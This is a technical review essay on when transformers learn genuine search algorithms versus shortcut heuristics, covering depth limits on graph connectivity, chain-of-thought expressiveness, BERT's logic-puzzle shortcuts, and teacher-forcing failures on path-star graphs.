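Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a chain of thought adds to what a transformer can compute. A chain whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little or nothing. If the chain grows in proportion to the input's length, the transformer can follow any process with a fixed set of states, including the rearrangement task. If it grows with the square of the input's length, the transformer can run a standard algorithm for connectivity.

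*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) restates the general limits. A transformer can reproduce $t$ steps of a simple computer with about $t$ written tokens, and a simple computer can reproduce $r$ tokens that a transformer writes about an input of length $n$ in roughly $r^2 + n^2$ steps. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports large gains in accuracy from chain of thought on tasks that are hard to do in parallel, especially for shallow transformers.

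Writing out tokens isn't always an efficient substitute for layers. Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer must write at least $k$ tokens to follow $k$ hops along a chain, unless it is very wide. The one-layer transformer has to follow the chain one link at a time, whereas a deeper network can double the distance it covers with each layer.

The same problem affects recurrent networks that read the input one token at a time and keep a running summary. They need either $k$ layers or a very large summary. A network that repeats its layers over the whole input keeps the advantage of doubling. Merrill and Sabharwal designed their connectivity transformer this way. It has 17 layers that run once, two that repeat and one at the end, so its 20 stored layers can handle a graph of any size if the two repeating layers run enough times.

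### The argument that scarcity favours heuristics

In this argument, the network can perform fewer serial steps than it needs to search $d$ moves ahead. Training favours whatever lowers the loss, a measure of the network's error, so the network learns a rule that correlates with the right answer.

The minimum in the first step can be much lower than $d$. On a graph it may grow only with the logarithm of $d$, though this is a conjecture. But doubling requires storing what is reachable from every vertex, which is feasible for a maze with a few dozen squares but not for chess, because chess has far too many positions. A network that searches over chess moves probably needs closer to one step per move, so a shortage of layers should limit it sooner.

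The second step may hold for only some of the problems a network is given. Brinkmann and colleagues' network had too few layers for its longest paths but still used backward chaining on the shorter ones. So a network with too few layers for some problems won't necessarily use heuristics for all of them.

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) directly supports the third step. It shows that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can handle distances up to $3^L$. In training, connected graphs with distances beyond that limit strengthened a rule based on counting edges, while graphs within it tended to weaken the rule. So the effect of a shortage of depth depends on how many training examples exceed the network's limit.

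The last step follows only if the training data contain a shortcut the network can learn. Too little depth prevents a network from learning the full search, but there may be no shortcut to learn instead. The degree rule, which picks the neighbour with the most outgoing edges, is useless on the seven-vertex graph. If every training graph had that shape, with arms too long for the network to trace, the network would have no shortcut and would guess.

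### The argument that scarcity favours search

The opposite argument is that limited storage favours search. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a long, complicated maze. A list of every turn on the way out would be long, while a general procedure for solving any maze is fairly short. If training favoured short descriptions, it might produce a network that could solve all mazes even though it was trained on only one.

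The same holds for the seven-vertex graph. Shuffling its labels gives 2,520 different graphs, and since either dead end can be the goal, there are 5,040 problems. A network could store all 5,040 answers, or it could store a single step of backward chaining and apply it twice. If the network has too few weights to store every answer, only the second option will get every problem right.

However, Hubinger and colleagues don't claim that smaller networks are more likely to search. They discuss simplicity, capacity and running time separately:

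- Simplicity favours search. Training that penalises complicated networks, or makes parts of a network share weights, should favour compressed policies. A limit on the network's size has a similar effect, because training has to get as much performance as possible out of the weights available.
- Greater capacity also favours search. A network that can express more algorithms is more likely to include one that searches, provided that search is useful for the task. They give recurrent networks as an example.
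- A penalty on running time favours heuristics, because it is cheaper to work out good rules during training than to search every time the network runs. Being able to save intermediate results reduces this disadvantage.

In their account, then, more capacity can favour either search or heuristics. A network has to be big enough to contain a search, but a much bigger one can also hold a large collection of rules. They don't say at what size one effect outweighs the other.

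They also offer a conjecture, which they call speculative, that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem ever searches. If this is right, it weakens the compression argument. A program can use a loop to describe a repeated step only once, but a circuit has no loops and needs new gates for every repetition. A feed-forward network is more like a circuit than a program in this respect, so a search with a short description may still need many weights.

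### How well the compression argument holds up

How much storage the repetition takes depends on the method. A transformer uses the same weights for every token, so one layer can extend the reachable sets of all the vertices at once. It stores that operation once for the whole graph but has to store it again for the next layer. Covering paths of 128 edges takes seven copies if each layer doubles the distance covered, but 128 copies if each layer moves back one edge. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the version that repeats its layers stores 20 of them and the version that doesn't stores 32. The extra layers add to the storage, but the total is still far less than storing an answer for every graph would take.

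Search also needs a model of the environment. In the graph tasks this takes little capacity, because the input lists all the edges. To benefit from looking ahead, a chess network has to store how every piece moves, which captures are possible and how to tell a good position from a bad one. Some of that knowledge would help a network of heuristics too, so a fair comparison counts only the additional capacity that search requires.

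The bigger weakness is that compression favours search when the alternative is a large collection of rules, but not when it is one crude rule. The degree rule is shorter than any search procedure. If it gives the right answer on 95% of the training examples, a network with very few weights may do best by learning it and getting the rest wrong. Hubinger and colleagues make the compression argument only for tasks where good performance requires a complex policy. They give tic-tac-toe as an example of a task that doesn't require one, because simple rules are enough to play it perfectly.

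Even when search is the most compact way to get high accuracy, training may not find it. Training usually relies on gradient descent, which reaches a solution through small improvements. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a search procedure may bring no benefit until much of it is in place. An incomplete set of useful heuristics, by contrast, still works on some problems.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* shows that a search procedure can fit in a very small network and still be hard to learn. A transformer with six layers and a hidden dimension of only 16 learned to search graphs of up to 41 vertices almost perfectly when its training data was designed to make heuristics useless. But among eight-layer networks of the same width, the share of training runs that succeeded fell towards zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 vertices, adding parameters didn't reliably reduce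 the amount of training needed to find the solution.

A shortage of serial steps was not the whole explanation either. In another experiment, the researchers gave the network a partly completed depth-first search and asked for the next vertex to visit. Three layers were enough for every graph size they tried, but the task still became harder to learn as the graphs grew.

### What each argument predicts

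The two arguments can both be right, because one is about a shortage of serial steps and the other is about a shortage of weights. They give different predictions for networks of different shapes.

A shallow, wide network has few serial steps and plenty of storage. By both arguments, it should rely heavily on heuristics, because it can't search far and has room for many rules. If it does search, it should use a parallel method such as reachable sets, and its accuracy should drop beyond a distance set by its depth. If the training data contain no useful shortcut, accuracy on longer paths should fall to chance.

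A narrow, deep network has many serial steps but fewer weights in each layer. Under the compression argument, it should store fewer separate rules and be more likely to learn search. Narrowness should also affect which kind of search it learns. For a graph of 128 vertices, a reachable set takes 128 bits, one for each vertex, whereas naming a single vertex takes 7. Backward chaining needs to track only one vertex at a time if the path doesn't branch, so it suits a narrow network better than tracking reachable sets does. Below a certain width, the network can't hold the edges it needs and will fail whatever method it uses.

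The case for search is strongest in a recurrent network that repeats its layers over the whole input. Such a network has more serial steps than a feed-forward network of the same size and stores the repeated operation only once. Some small recurrent networks learn to plan. But training still has to produce the search procedure, and there may be little pressure towards it if a crude rule gets nearly every training example right.

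To test these predictions, researchers would have to vary one resource at a time. If they halved both the depth and the width of a network and it relied more on heuristics, the cause could be too few serial steps or too little room to hold the problem. A better comparison is between 24 layers of width 512 and 6 layers of width 1,024, which have about the same number of weights. If the serial-steps argument is right, the shallower network should switch to heuristics at shorter path lengths than the deeper one. They could then keep the depth at 24 and reduce the width, while leaving each token enough room for the information a search needs. If the compression argument is right, the network should search more as it loses weights. If it instead replaces many rules with one crude rule, then a shortage of weights favours simplicity but not search.

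## How too little depth produces a shortcut: graph connectivity

In *When Do Transformers Learn Heuristics for Graph Connectivity?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested the argument that models with too few serial steps tend to learn heuristics. Their February 2026 revision is titled *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity, But Only with the Right Data*.

The task was graph connectivity, in which the network has to decide, for each pair of vertices, whether a path joins them. This isn't search, because the network never chooses an action, but a shortcut would undermine any search that relied on the network's answers.

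### A network that fails on easy graphs

Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random undirected graphs with 20 vertices. Each of the 190 possible edges had an 8% chance of being present, so an average graph had about 15 edges. The network received one token per vertex, listing that vertex's edges, and scored every pair of vertices. It trained on a billion graphs, each used once. Since there are more than $10^{57}$ possible labelled graphs of this size, it couldn't have memorised the answers to most of them.

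The network was almost perfect on new random graphs, even though the researchers counted a graph as correct only if the network got every pair of vertices right. They then tested it on two kinds of graph that look much easier. One kind consists of two separate chains of ten vertices, and the other of two separate cliques of ten vertices (groups in which every vertex has an edge to every other). The network got almost none of these graphs completely right.

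This measure is strict because a network fails a graph if it gets even one of the 190 pairs wrong. The test graphs of each kind differ only in their labels, so a network with one systematic mistake may fail all of them. But a network that had learned to follow paths would get both kinds right.

Too little depth doesn't obviously explain the failure. Two vertices in the same chain are at most nine steps apart, and two layers are enough to cover that distance. The networks still failed when Ye and colleagues tried more layers and many other training settings.

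### Why each layer triples the distance

To find out what was going wrong, the researchers analysed a simplified network called a disentangled transformer. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to the residual stream, where it mixes with the output of earlier layers. A disentangled transformer places each layer's output next to the earlier ones, so the list of numbers for each vertex doubles in length with every layer. This makes it easier to trace where information came from. The network has attention but no MLPs. Ye and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a disentangled transformer can reproduce any standard transformer made only of attention layers.

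The input includes a table, $M$, with a row and a column for every vertex. An entry is 1 if the two vertices share an edge or are the same vertex, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying $M$ by itself counts walks through the graph. Each entry of $M^k$ is the number of ways to get from one vertex to another in $k$ steps, where staying put counts as a step. The entry is above zero exactly when the two vertices are at most $k$ steps apart. For a chain of four vertices, 1–2–3–4, the row for vertex 1 is:

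| Power | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $M^2$ | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| $M^3$ | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The last zero disappears at the third power because vertex 4 is three steps from vertex 1. A network can therefore solve connectivity by computing a high enough power of $M$ and checking which entries are above zero. This is the reachable-sets method, using counts instead of sets.

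One attention layer can triple the distance covered. Suppose each vertex has a list of everything within $m$ steps. A vertex attends to any other vertex whose list overlaps with its own, which can be up to $2m$ steps away, and copies that vertex's list, which extends another $m$ steps. In matrix terms, the layer computes

$$M^m \times M^m \times M^m = M^{3m}.$$

In a chain of ten vertices numbered in order, vertex 1's list starts as 1 and 2, and vertex 3's starts as 2, 3 and 4. Both lists contain 2, so the first layer copies vertex 3's list into vertex 1's, which now reaches vertex 4, three steps away. Vertex 1's list is then 1 to 4, and vertex 7's is 4 to 10. These overlap at 4, so the second layer copies vertex 7's list into vertex 1's, which now reaches vertex 10, nine steps away. In general, $L$ layers can reach a distance of $3^L$, so three layers can reach 27.

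Ye and colleagues also proved that this network can't reliably go further, provided that none of its weights are negative and the graph is large enough. Without negative weights, nothing a layer adds can be cancelled by a later one. There are then two possibilities:

- On some graph, the network links two vertices that have no path between them. The researchers trace which vertices caused the mistake, keep the edges among them, and arrange enough of the others into a chain $3^L + 1$ steps long. Because nothing cancels the mistake, the network also makes it on the new graph.
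- The network never makes such a mistake. It can then pass information only between vertices whose lists really do overlap, so its range grows at most threefold per layer. It misses the connection between two vertices that are $3^L + 1$ steps apart.

Either way, the network gets some graph with a longest distance of $3^L + 1$ wrong. (For a graph in several pieces, the longest distance means the longest within any one piece.) The proof works for graphs with at least $\tfrac{7}{3} \cdot 3^L + 2$ vertices, which is 9, 23 and 65 for one, two and three layers.

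The measurements agree with the proof. A two-layer disentangled transformer trained on 24-vertex graphs was more than 99% accurate on pairs up to 9 steps apart, and a three-layer one trained on 64-vertex graphs was equally accurate up to 27 steps. Neither was reliable at greater distances, even though training allowed negative weights. A standard two-layer transformer also reached its limit at 9 steps, although it has MLPs, which could in principle perform some of the computation that the proof assigns to attention. This is evidence that the limit applies more widely than the proof does, but only for networks trained on random graphs.

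### An algorithm and a shortcut in the same weights

The vertex labels are arbitrary, so relabelling a graph shouldn't change which vertices the network links. If the weights are non-negative and every layer respects this symmetry, the weights $W$ in each layer must have the form

$$W = A \otimes I + B \otimes J.$$

$I$ is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $J$ is a table of all ones. $A$ and $B$ are small tables of numbers that set the strength of each part, and $\otimes$ multiplies a whole copy of $I$ or $J$ by each of those numbers. Ye and colleagues call the two parts channels.

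Their effect is easiest to see in the first layer. Let $N_i$ be the list containing vertex $i$ and its neighbours. If we consider only the comparison between these lists, the attention between vertices $i$ and $k$ is proportional to

$$a \times |N_i \cap N_k| \; + \; b \times |N_i| \times |N_k|,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are entries of $A$ and $B$. The first term counts the vertices that appear on both lists. It is above zero only if a path joins $i$ and $k$, and repeating the comparison over several layers gives the powers of $M$. This is the algorithm.

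The second term, the heuristic, multiplies the lengths of the lists. It depends only on degree, so it treats two vertices as connected if both have many edges.

On two cliques of ten, every list has ten entries. The algorithm gives $10a$ to two vertices in the same clique, which share all ten entries, and zero to two vertices in different cliques, which share none. The heuristic gives $100b$ to all the pairs, both the 90 that are connected and the 100 that aren't. If $b$ is large enough to matter, a vertex in one clique copies the list of a vertex in the other, and the network links vertices that have no path between them.

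Two chains are even worse for this rule. A vertex at the end of a chain has two entries on its list, and a vertex in the middle has three:

| Pair of vertices | Product of list lengths | Is there a path? |
|---|---|---|
| In the same clique | 100 | Yes |
| In different cliques | 100 | No |
| At opposite ends of one chain | 4 | Yes |
| In the middle of different chains | 9 | No |

Any cut-off low enough to accept the ends of one chain also accepts vertices in different chains.

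The rule works much better on random graphs. With 20 vertices and an 8% chance of each edge, about four vertices on average have no edges. Many of the rest usually belong to one large component, meaning a group of vertices joined by paths. Two vertices with several edges each are therefore likely to be in the same component. The rule does well in training because it picks out that component, but it fails on graphs with two large components.

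Ye and colleagues trained disentangled transformers with one, two and three layers, and the weights of all three came close to this form without being forced to. So a trained network can contain both an algorithm and a heuristic, and their relative strength affects how well it works on unfamiliar graphs.

### How training strengthens one or the other

The researchers tracked this mixture during training in a one-layer network, using 4,096 random graphs with eight vertices. Both channels grew for about the first 200 of 10,000 steps, because the network was still giving low scores to most connected pairs and either channel could raise those scores.

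After that, the training data determined what happened to the heuristic. Let $q_{ij}$ be the probability the network gives to a path between $i$ and $j$, and let $D_{ij}$ be how much a stronger heuristic would raise that pair's score. The effect of the heuristic on the loss depends on

$$\sum_{\text{pairs with no path}} D_{ij} \; - \; \sum_{\text{pairs with a path}} \frac{1 - q_{ij}}{q_{ij}} \, D_{ij},$$

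averaged over the training graphs. Training weakens the heuristic when this is positive and strengthens it when it is negative.

The fraction in the second sum makes missed connections count heavily. It is about 0.01 for a connected pair that the network gives a probability of 99%, and 99 for a pair it gives 1%. Once the algorithm has learned the connections it can reach, those pairs hardly affect the balance, but connected pairs it can't reach still do.

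Suppose the network has one layer, so the algorithm can connect nodes up to three steps apart. On a graph of two separate triangles, the algorithm finds every connection, so the heuristic can add almost nothing. But a stronger heuristic would raise the scores of the nine pairs of nodes with no path between them, so training on this graph weakens the heuristic.

A single chain of five vertices has the opposite effect. Its two ends are four steps apart, which is too far for the algorithm, but the heuristic can raise their score. The graph has no unconnected pairs, so strengthening the heuristic can't cause errors on it. Ye and colleagues proved that this holds for every connected graph with distances greater than $3^L$, as long as the heuristic acts on at least one pair that the network hasn't fully learned.

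Suppose the graph also contains a separate chain of three vertices next to the chain of five. The algorithm can't reach one connection, and 15 pairs have no path between them. For simplicity, suppose too that a stronger heuristic raises every score equally and that the algorithm has learned all the other connections. If the network gives the missed connection a probability of 1%, that pair contributes 99 to the second sum, compared with 15 from the unconnected pairs, so training strengthens the heuristic. As the probability rises, the pair's contribution falls, and the two sides balance at 1 in 16, or about 6%. In this example, the heuristic remains but is fairly weak.

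Mixed graphs like this one matter because connected graphs were rare in the original experiment, where the average graph had about four vertices with no edges. Much of the pressure towards the heuristic probably came from graphs with one long component and some vertices outside it. The proof about connected graphs doesn't cover these graphs, and their effect depends on the balance between the two sums.

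The proof that training removes the heuristic also assumes that the first sum exceeds the second on average. Under that assumption, Ye and colleagues show that the heuristic's weights must be zero wherever training converges. They also prove that a version of gradient descent with a small penalty on large weights approaches such points. The analysis explains which graphs push training toward the heuristic and which push it away, but it doesn't give the share of long-distance graphs at which training starts to favor the heuristic.

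### Matching the training data to the depth

The analysis suggests a remedy that leaves the network alone, which is to remove training graphs with distances beyond $3^L$. In the one-layer network, this raised the algorithm's share of the weights to nearly 100% and stopped the heuristic from growing. (The researchers measured each channel's share of the sum of the squared weights.)

They then compared different limits on the distances in the training graphs. The network had one layer and a capacity of 3, and they tested it on pairs of separate chains:

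| Longest distance in training | Chains of length 2 | Chains of length 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Learned | Failed |
| 3 | Learned | Learned |
| 4 | Struggled | Struggled |

A distance limit of 3 worked best overall, though accuracy also depended on how many edges the training graphs had. Raising the limit to 4 made the network rely more on the heuristic, and it then did worse even on short chains that the algorithm could have handled.

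The failure with a limit of 2 has a different cause. The algorithm could have reached three steps, but the training graphs contained no connection that long. Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to transformers' general difficulty with problems longer than those in training. The layer's structure suggests a more specific reason. A vertex can reach two steps by attending to its immediate neighbours and copying their lists. To reach three, it has to attend to vertices that only share a neighbour with it. Training with a limit of 2 never requires the network to do this, so it may not learn to do it strongly enough.

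A network can tolerate some graphs beyond its capacity in its training data. When Ye and colleagues mixed a small proportion of them back in, the algorithm remained dominant. Even with a trace of the heuristic, the network still solved separate chains perfectly as long as the algorithm's share of the weights was above roughly 90%. They conclude that a small enough proportion of these graphs is safe, but they don't derive the threshold.

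The remedy also worked on the standard two-layer transformer from the original experiment. Ye and colleagues retrained it on random 20-vertex graphs, leaving out any with distances above 9. It could then solve the two-chain graphs, which the same network trained on unrestricted graphs still couldn't, and it did better on the two cliques.

This is good evidence that two layers were enough for the test. The original network learned a shortcut because some of its training graphs needed more depth than it had. That shortcut caused errors even on graphs that needed no more than two layers, such as the cliques, where every connected pair is only one step apart.

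The comparison is less conclusive about why the remedy works. Removing graphs with long distances also changes the mix of degrees and component sizes, which could affect how useful the heuristic is. The experiment with limits of 2, 3 and 4 makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, because the best limit matched the network's capacity. Repeating the experiment with deeper networks would give stronger evidence if the best limit rose to 9 with two layers and 27 with three.

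### Why adding layers didn't help

Ye and colleagues found that deeper networks also failed, and their theory doesn't fully explain why. Adding layers seems like another solution if some training graphs need more depth than the network has.

In a graph with 20 vertices, connected vertices are at most 19 steps apart. A three-layer version of the simplified network can cover 27 steps, so all the original training graphs would be within its capacity. Training would penalise the heuristic on the many disconnected graphs and would never reward it for detecting connections too long for the algorithm. According to the theory, the network should therefore learn the algorithm.

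Ye and colleagues argue that most training graphs should be within a network's capacity and that some should reach its limit. A graph with 20 vertices can't contain a distance of 27, so by this standard the extra layer takes the network from too little capacity for its training graphs to more than they require.

That may be part of the answer, but the one-layer experiment suggests there is more to it. Although the network trained on distances up to 2 failed on chains of length 3, it learned to handle chains of length 2. A deeper network trained on random graphs should likewise handle the distances it saw often in training, and it would need only the shortest of these to get the cliques right.

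At least two other explanations are possible. Long distances are uncommon in random graphs of this size, so the training data may contain too few of them for a network to learn the later steps of the algorithm well, even if it has enough layers. The deeper networks were also standard transformers, whose MLPs could support shortcuts that the two-channel analysis leaves out. Researchers could separate these explanations by training deeper networks on data with many more long paths, then checking whether the networks still linked separate cliques.

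Too little depth can lead a network to learn a shortcut, but enough depth doesn't guarantee that it learns the algorithm. The training data also have to include long paths, but few that are longer than the network can follow.

### Connectivity in other settings

*Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) also reports that transformers struggle with graphs that have many separate chains, though in a rather different task. The transformers learned a graph's connections from training examples, each giving a pair of vertices and whether they were connected, rather than reading the whole graph as input. They also did worse on grids with more dimensions. Making the networks bigger helped them learn grids, but for both kinds of graph, making the graphs bigger helped more.

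These results fit the broader finding that extra capacity can matter less than the training data, but they don't test the $3^L$ limit. Ye and colleagues' networks received every edge at once and had to follow paths within a few layers. The networks here had to store the graph in their weights during training, so they could fail because they hadn't learned the edges properly, even if they had enough layers to follow a path.

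Ye and colleagues' task is also unusually simple. Each vertex has its own token with a complete list of its edges, and the main shortcut is simple enough to isolate in the weights. A language model given a description of a road network would first have to extract the connections from the text, and it might use shortcuts based on wording or sentence order. The 3 in $3^L$ comes from how attention combines these particular edge lists, so there is no reason to expect the same number in a chess network or a language model.

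The more general mechanism could still apply elsewhere. Training examples that are too hard for a network to solve would strengthen a heuristic that then causes mistakes on easier problems. But training data can also reward a shortcut when the network has enough layers for every example. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* found that whether small transformers learned to search directed graphs depended on the training distribution.

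## Shortcuts that come from the training data

If a small network has enough layers to solve every training example by search and still learns a heuristic, the heuristic comes from the training data rather than the network's size. A larger model trained on the same data might learn it too.

### Logic puzzles that BERT could have solved

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) showed this in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* with BERT, an early transformer language model with 12 layers. They gave it puzzles made of facts ("Alice is smart"), rules ("if Alice is smart, then she is evil") and a question ("is Alice evil?"). The standard method is forward chaining, which applies every rule whose conditions are known to be true, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats. The puzzles needed at most six rounds. They require several steps in order, but not search, because they don't involve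 choosing an action.

Before training anything, the researchers worked out by hand a set of weights that makes BERT do forward chaining. The first layer reads the puzzle and the later layers apply the rules. This version solved every puzzle of up to ten rounds while using only a small part of the network. BERT therefore had enough depth and parameters for the task.

The researchers then trained ordinary copies of BERT on puzzles generated in two ways. In the first, they picked random facts and rules and worked out what followed. In the second, they chose which statements would be true, then wrote facts and rules to match. Either method could produce any puzzle, but some kinds were more common under one than under the other. Each dataset had 560,000 puzzles, with equal numbers at each depth from zero to six.

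| Trained on | Tested on | 0 rounds | 1 round | 3 rounds | 6 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 99.8% | 96.0% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 66.9% | 54.2% | 69.2% |

Forward chaining works equally well on both kinds of puzzle, so neither network had fully learned it. Training on a mixture of the two didn't solve the problem. The resulting network was 95.6% accurate on six-round puzzles from the mixture, but only 55.2% when the researchers slightly changed the answers-first method to allow more alternative proofs.

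This is partly because BERT was using the number of rules to predict the answer. Adding a rule can allow new conclusions without invalidating old ones, so puzzles with more rules tend to have the answer "yes". In the rules-first data, the answer was "yes" for about 50% of puzzles with 38 rules and 93% of those with 80. Zhang and colleagues made a balanced dataset in which "yes" and "no" were equally common for each number of rules up to 80. The network trained on the original rules-first data got 88.3% of the six-round puzzles in this set right, down from 95.5%. A network trained on the balanced data did better on answers-first puzzles, getting 68.1% right at six rounds instead of 57.3%.

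Since 68.1% is still poor, the number of rules can't be the only problem. The researchers suggest that BERT combines many such features, some too complicated for a person to identify. The rules-first network might also have learned to do a few rounds of real forward chaining, since it scored 96.0% on three-round puzzles of the other kind. That is much less plausible for the answers-first network, which often failed after a single round.

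### Copying the next edge

In these puzzles, the clue was in the question. Language models can also get clues from the answer, because researchers usually train them with teacher forcing. The model learns to predict each token of an answer while seeing the correct tokens before it. Bachmann and Nagarajan argued that this can prevent a model from learning to plan.

On the seven-vertex graph from earlier, the correct path is 1, 2, 3, 4. A model shown the correct 2 can find 3 by copying the next edge, and then 4 in the same way, but this shortcut doesn't help with the first step, from 1 to 2. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

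The full path could have taught the model to work backwards from 4 to 3 and from 3 to 2. But once the model can copy its way along an arm, its predictions for 3 and 4 are already right, so they no longer push it to learn anything else. It then has to learn the whole backward procedure from the first step alone. If the procedure has $l$ stages and the network could do any of $c$ operations at each, there are

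$$c^l$$

possible procedures. With ten operations and four stages, that makes 10,000. Under Bachmann and Nagarajan's assumptions, a procedure with even one wrong stage gives no better answers than guessing, so training gets no sign that it is close. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) adds that a wrong first step at run time can lead to further errors, since the model then continues from its own mistake.

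Bachmann and Nagarajan tested this on a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, a recurrent model. They trained each on 200,000 star graphs with the same shape but different labels. The models learned the training graphs perfectly. But on new graphs with $d$ arms, they chose the right arm about one time in $d$, no better than chance. When given a random first step, the models almost always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

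Models trained to write the path backwards, from goal to start, solved the task easily. This shows that they could learn each lookup, but not that they could do all the lookups in one forward pass, because they got a new pass for every vertex they wrote. Better evidence that they could comes from training that hid the earlier part of the correct answer, so the model had nothing to copy. Most models couldn't learn even the training data this way, but some solved the easier graphs, including the first step. The one whose progress the researchers tracked learned the later vertices in the path first, as it would if it were working backwards.

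*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) shows that copying alone does not explain the failure. Networks trained to give only the first step had no later path to copy, yet they still failed every time. Copying therefore affects the first step indirectly. When a network can predict the later steps by copying, it loses the training signal from them that might have helped it learn the first. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept this reading of their argument.

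The order of the edges also made a large difference. When Frydenlund kept the edges of each arm together and in order, and put the start and goal before the graph, his six-layer network learned the task in every run, on graphs with two to five arms. It never learned the task when the edges were shuffled. He proved that a transformer of this type can solve the shuffled version, but the solution is complicated because each token can receive information only from earlier ones. He therefore expects the problem to affect tasks in which a model has to piece a graph together from scattered edges, but doubts that it affects next-token prediction in general.

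### Training data that makes search pay

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* gives the clearest evidence that training data can determine whether a network searches. The researchers trained the same small network on three kinds of graph, each time to predict only the next vertex on a path to the goal. It had six layers, a width of 16 and one attention head per layer, and every token could attend to every other. Since the architecture stayed the same, differences in capacity couldn't explain the results.

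A problem's lookahead measures its difficulty. It is the length of the path to the goal or of the longest wrong branch, whichever is shorter. A problem whose goal is ten edges away has a lookahead of only two if every wrong branch ends after two edges.

The three kinds of training data were:

- Naive graphs. The researchers put the vertices in a line, drew edges to each one from up to four earlier vertices, and shuffled the labels. The lookahead was usually one or two, and values above six almost never occurred, even in graphs of 41 vertices.
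- Star graphs. Both the number of arms and their length varied from graph to graph.
- Balanced graphs. The researchers chose a lookahead between 1 and 20, with each value equally likely, and built a path of that length to the goal. They then added wrong branches that were at least as long.

The balanced graphs still contained clues. The start was the only vertex with no incoming edge, and every other vertex had exactly one. The researchers therefore added a chain leading into the start. They also added vertices with up to three edges in each direction, and tended to connect them to vertices that already had many edges. This gave some vertices a high degree whether or not they were on the way to the goal.

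After 883 million examples, the network trained on naive graphs had low accuracy at larger lookaheads, including a lookahead of five, which was in its training data. The network trained on star graphs did reasonably well on balanced graphs but less well on naive ones. The network trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three types of graph.

The researchers attribute the naive network's failure to a shortage of hard examples. A rule that works for lookaheads of one or two would have been right on most of its training graphs, so learning more would have improved its training performance only a little. They didn't identify the rule the network used, though, and it might have learned a search that only went a few steps. Either way, the results with balanced data show that a network of this size could have done better.

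The researchers also tried writing each edge as a sentence, such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus". Networks trained on these sentences learned in much the same way, so the results don't depend on presenting the graph as a list of symbols.

### Tracing the learned search

Nearly perfect accuracy doesn't prove that a network searches, so the researchers also examined how it reached its answers. They suspected that it used reachable sets, a method they call path-merging because each step merges the sets of two vertices.

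To check, they took one input at a time and changed individual attention weights to see which ones affected the answer. For each weight that mattered, they replaced vertex labels or removed position information to find out what the attention depended on. They then linked these operations from input to output. They counted an example as path-merging if an unbroken series of merges carried information to the final token about every vertex on the correct path.

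The method found path-merging in almost all the examples the researchers tested on trained networks, but not in an untrained network with random weights. This control matters because a method that searches through many attention operations might find a pattern anywhere. But it is fairly easy to pass, since a network with random weights hasn't learned any useful way to solve the task. A network trained to use a known shortcut would be a harder test. The researchers also acknowledge that their networks might use other algorithms or heuristics alongside path-merging.

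A learned search algorithm can still have limits that come from the training data. When trained only on lookaheads of up to 12, the network could also handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer. The same architecture managed 20 when its training data included lookaheads that long, so capacity wasn't the obstacle. Starting from a single edge, five layers that each doubled the distance covered would reach 32 edges. But the network often merged smaller sets than it could have, because it had more layers than it needed and training did not reward efficiency. A sharp drop in accuracy just beyond the training range is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on heuristics.

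### Larger graphs and larger networks

Even with good data, successful runs became rare as the graphs grew. For each graph size, the researchers trained 14 eight-layer networks from different random starting weights and counted a run as successful if it reached 99.5% accuracy on the training data within 236 million examples.

On graphs of up to 31 vertices, larger networks learned part of the task and reached a plateau sooner, but they didn't consistently get from there to the full solution faster. A different type of transformer, closer to current language models, showed the same pattern.

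Breaking the search into written steps did not remove the difficulty either. When trained to continue a depth-first search, larger networks learned from fewer examples but needed more computation overall. In another version, the network chose a visited vertex that still had unexplored neighbours and then named one of those neighbours. This task again became harder as the graphs grew, and increasing the network's size didn't help.

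The paper's abstract concludes from this that increasing scale will not lead to robust search. Its final section is more cautious and allows that much larger models might learn to search. This caution is justified because the comparison covered only small networks, with four runs at each size. On this task, a network may also stay on the plateau for a long time and then suddenly find the solution, so it is hard to predict from the early part of a run whether it will succeed.

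Large language models also learn from different data. These small networks trained only on graph problems, so they had to learn from those how to read an edge and how to combine edges. A language model may already have learned useful operations from other text, such as finding an earlier occurrence of a word and copying what follows. But nobody balances ordinary text to remove shortcuts, so a language model may be less likely to learn to search than a network trained on balanced graphs.

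### A fallback that suited the training trees

A heuristic can also come from both too little depth and a shortcut in the training data. Brinkmann and colleagues' network could trace only five edges back from the goal, so it needed another method for longer paths. It learned to avoid dead ends in particular because that rule worked on the trees it trained on.

In those trees, the goal was always a dead end. When the goal was more than five edges away, the correct next vertex couldn't be a dead end, so the rule never excluded the right answer. The trees had 16 vertices, and a path of eight edges uses nine of them. That leaves seven for side branches, so the branches off long paths were often short.

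The last two layers carried out the rule by adding and subtracting. They ignored edges leaving the current vertex. Every other edge raised the score of the vertex it started from and lowered the score of the vertex it led to. Suppose the current vertex, 1, leads to 2 and 3, and 2 leads to 4 and 5. The edges from 2 to 4 and 5 raise the score of 2 twice, while 3 stays at zero because it leads nowhere, so the network favours 2 even if the goal is 3.

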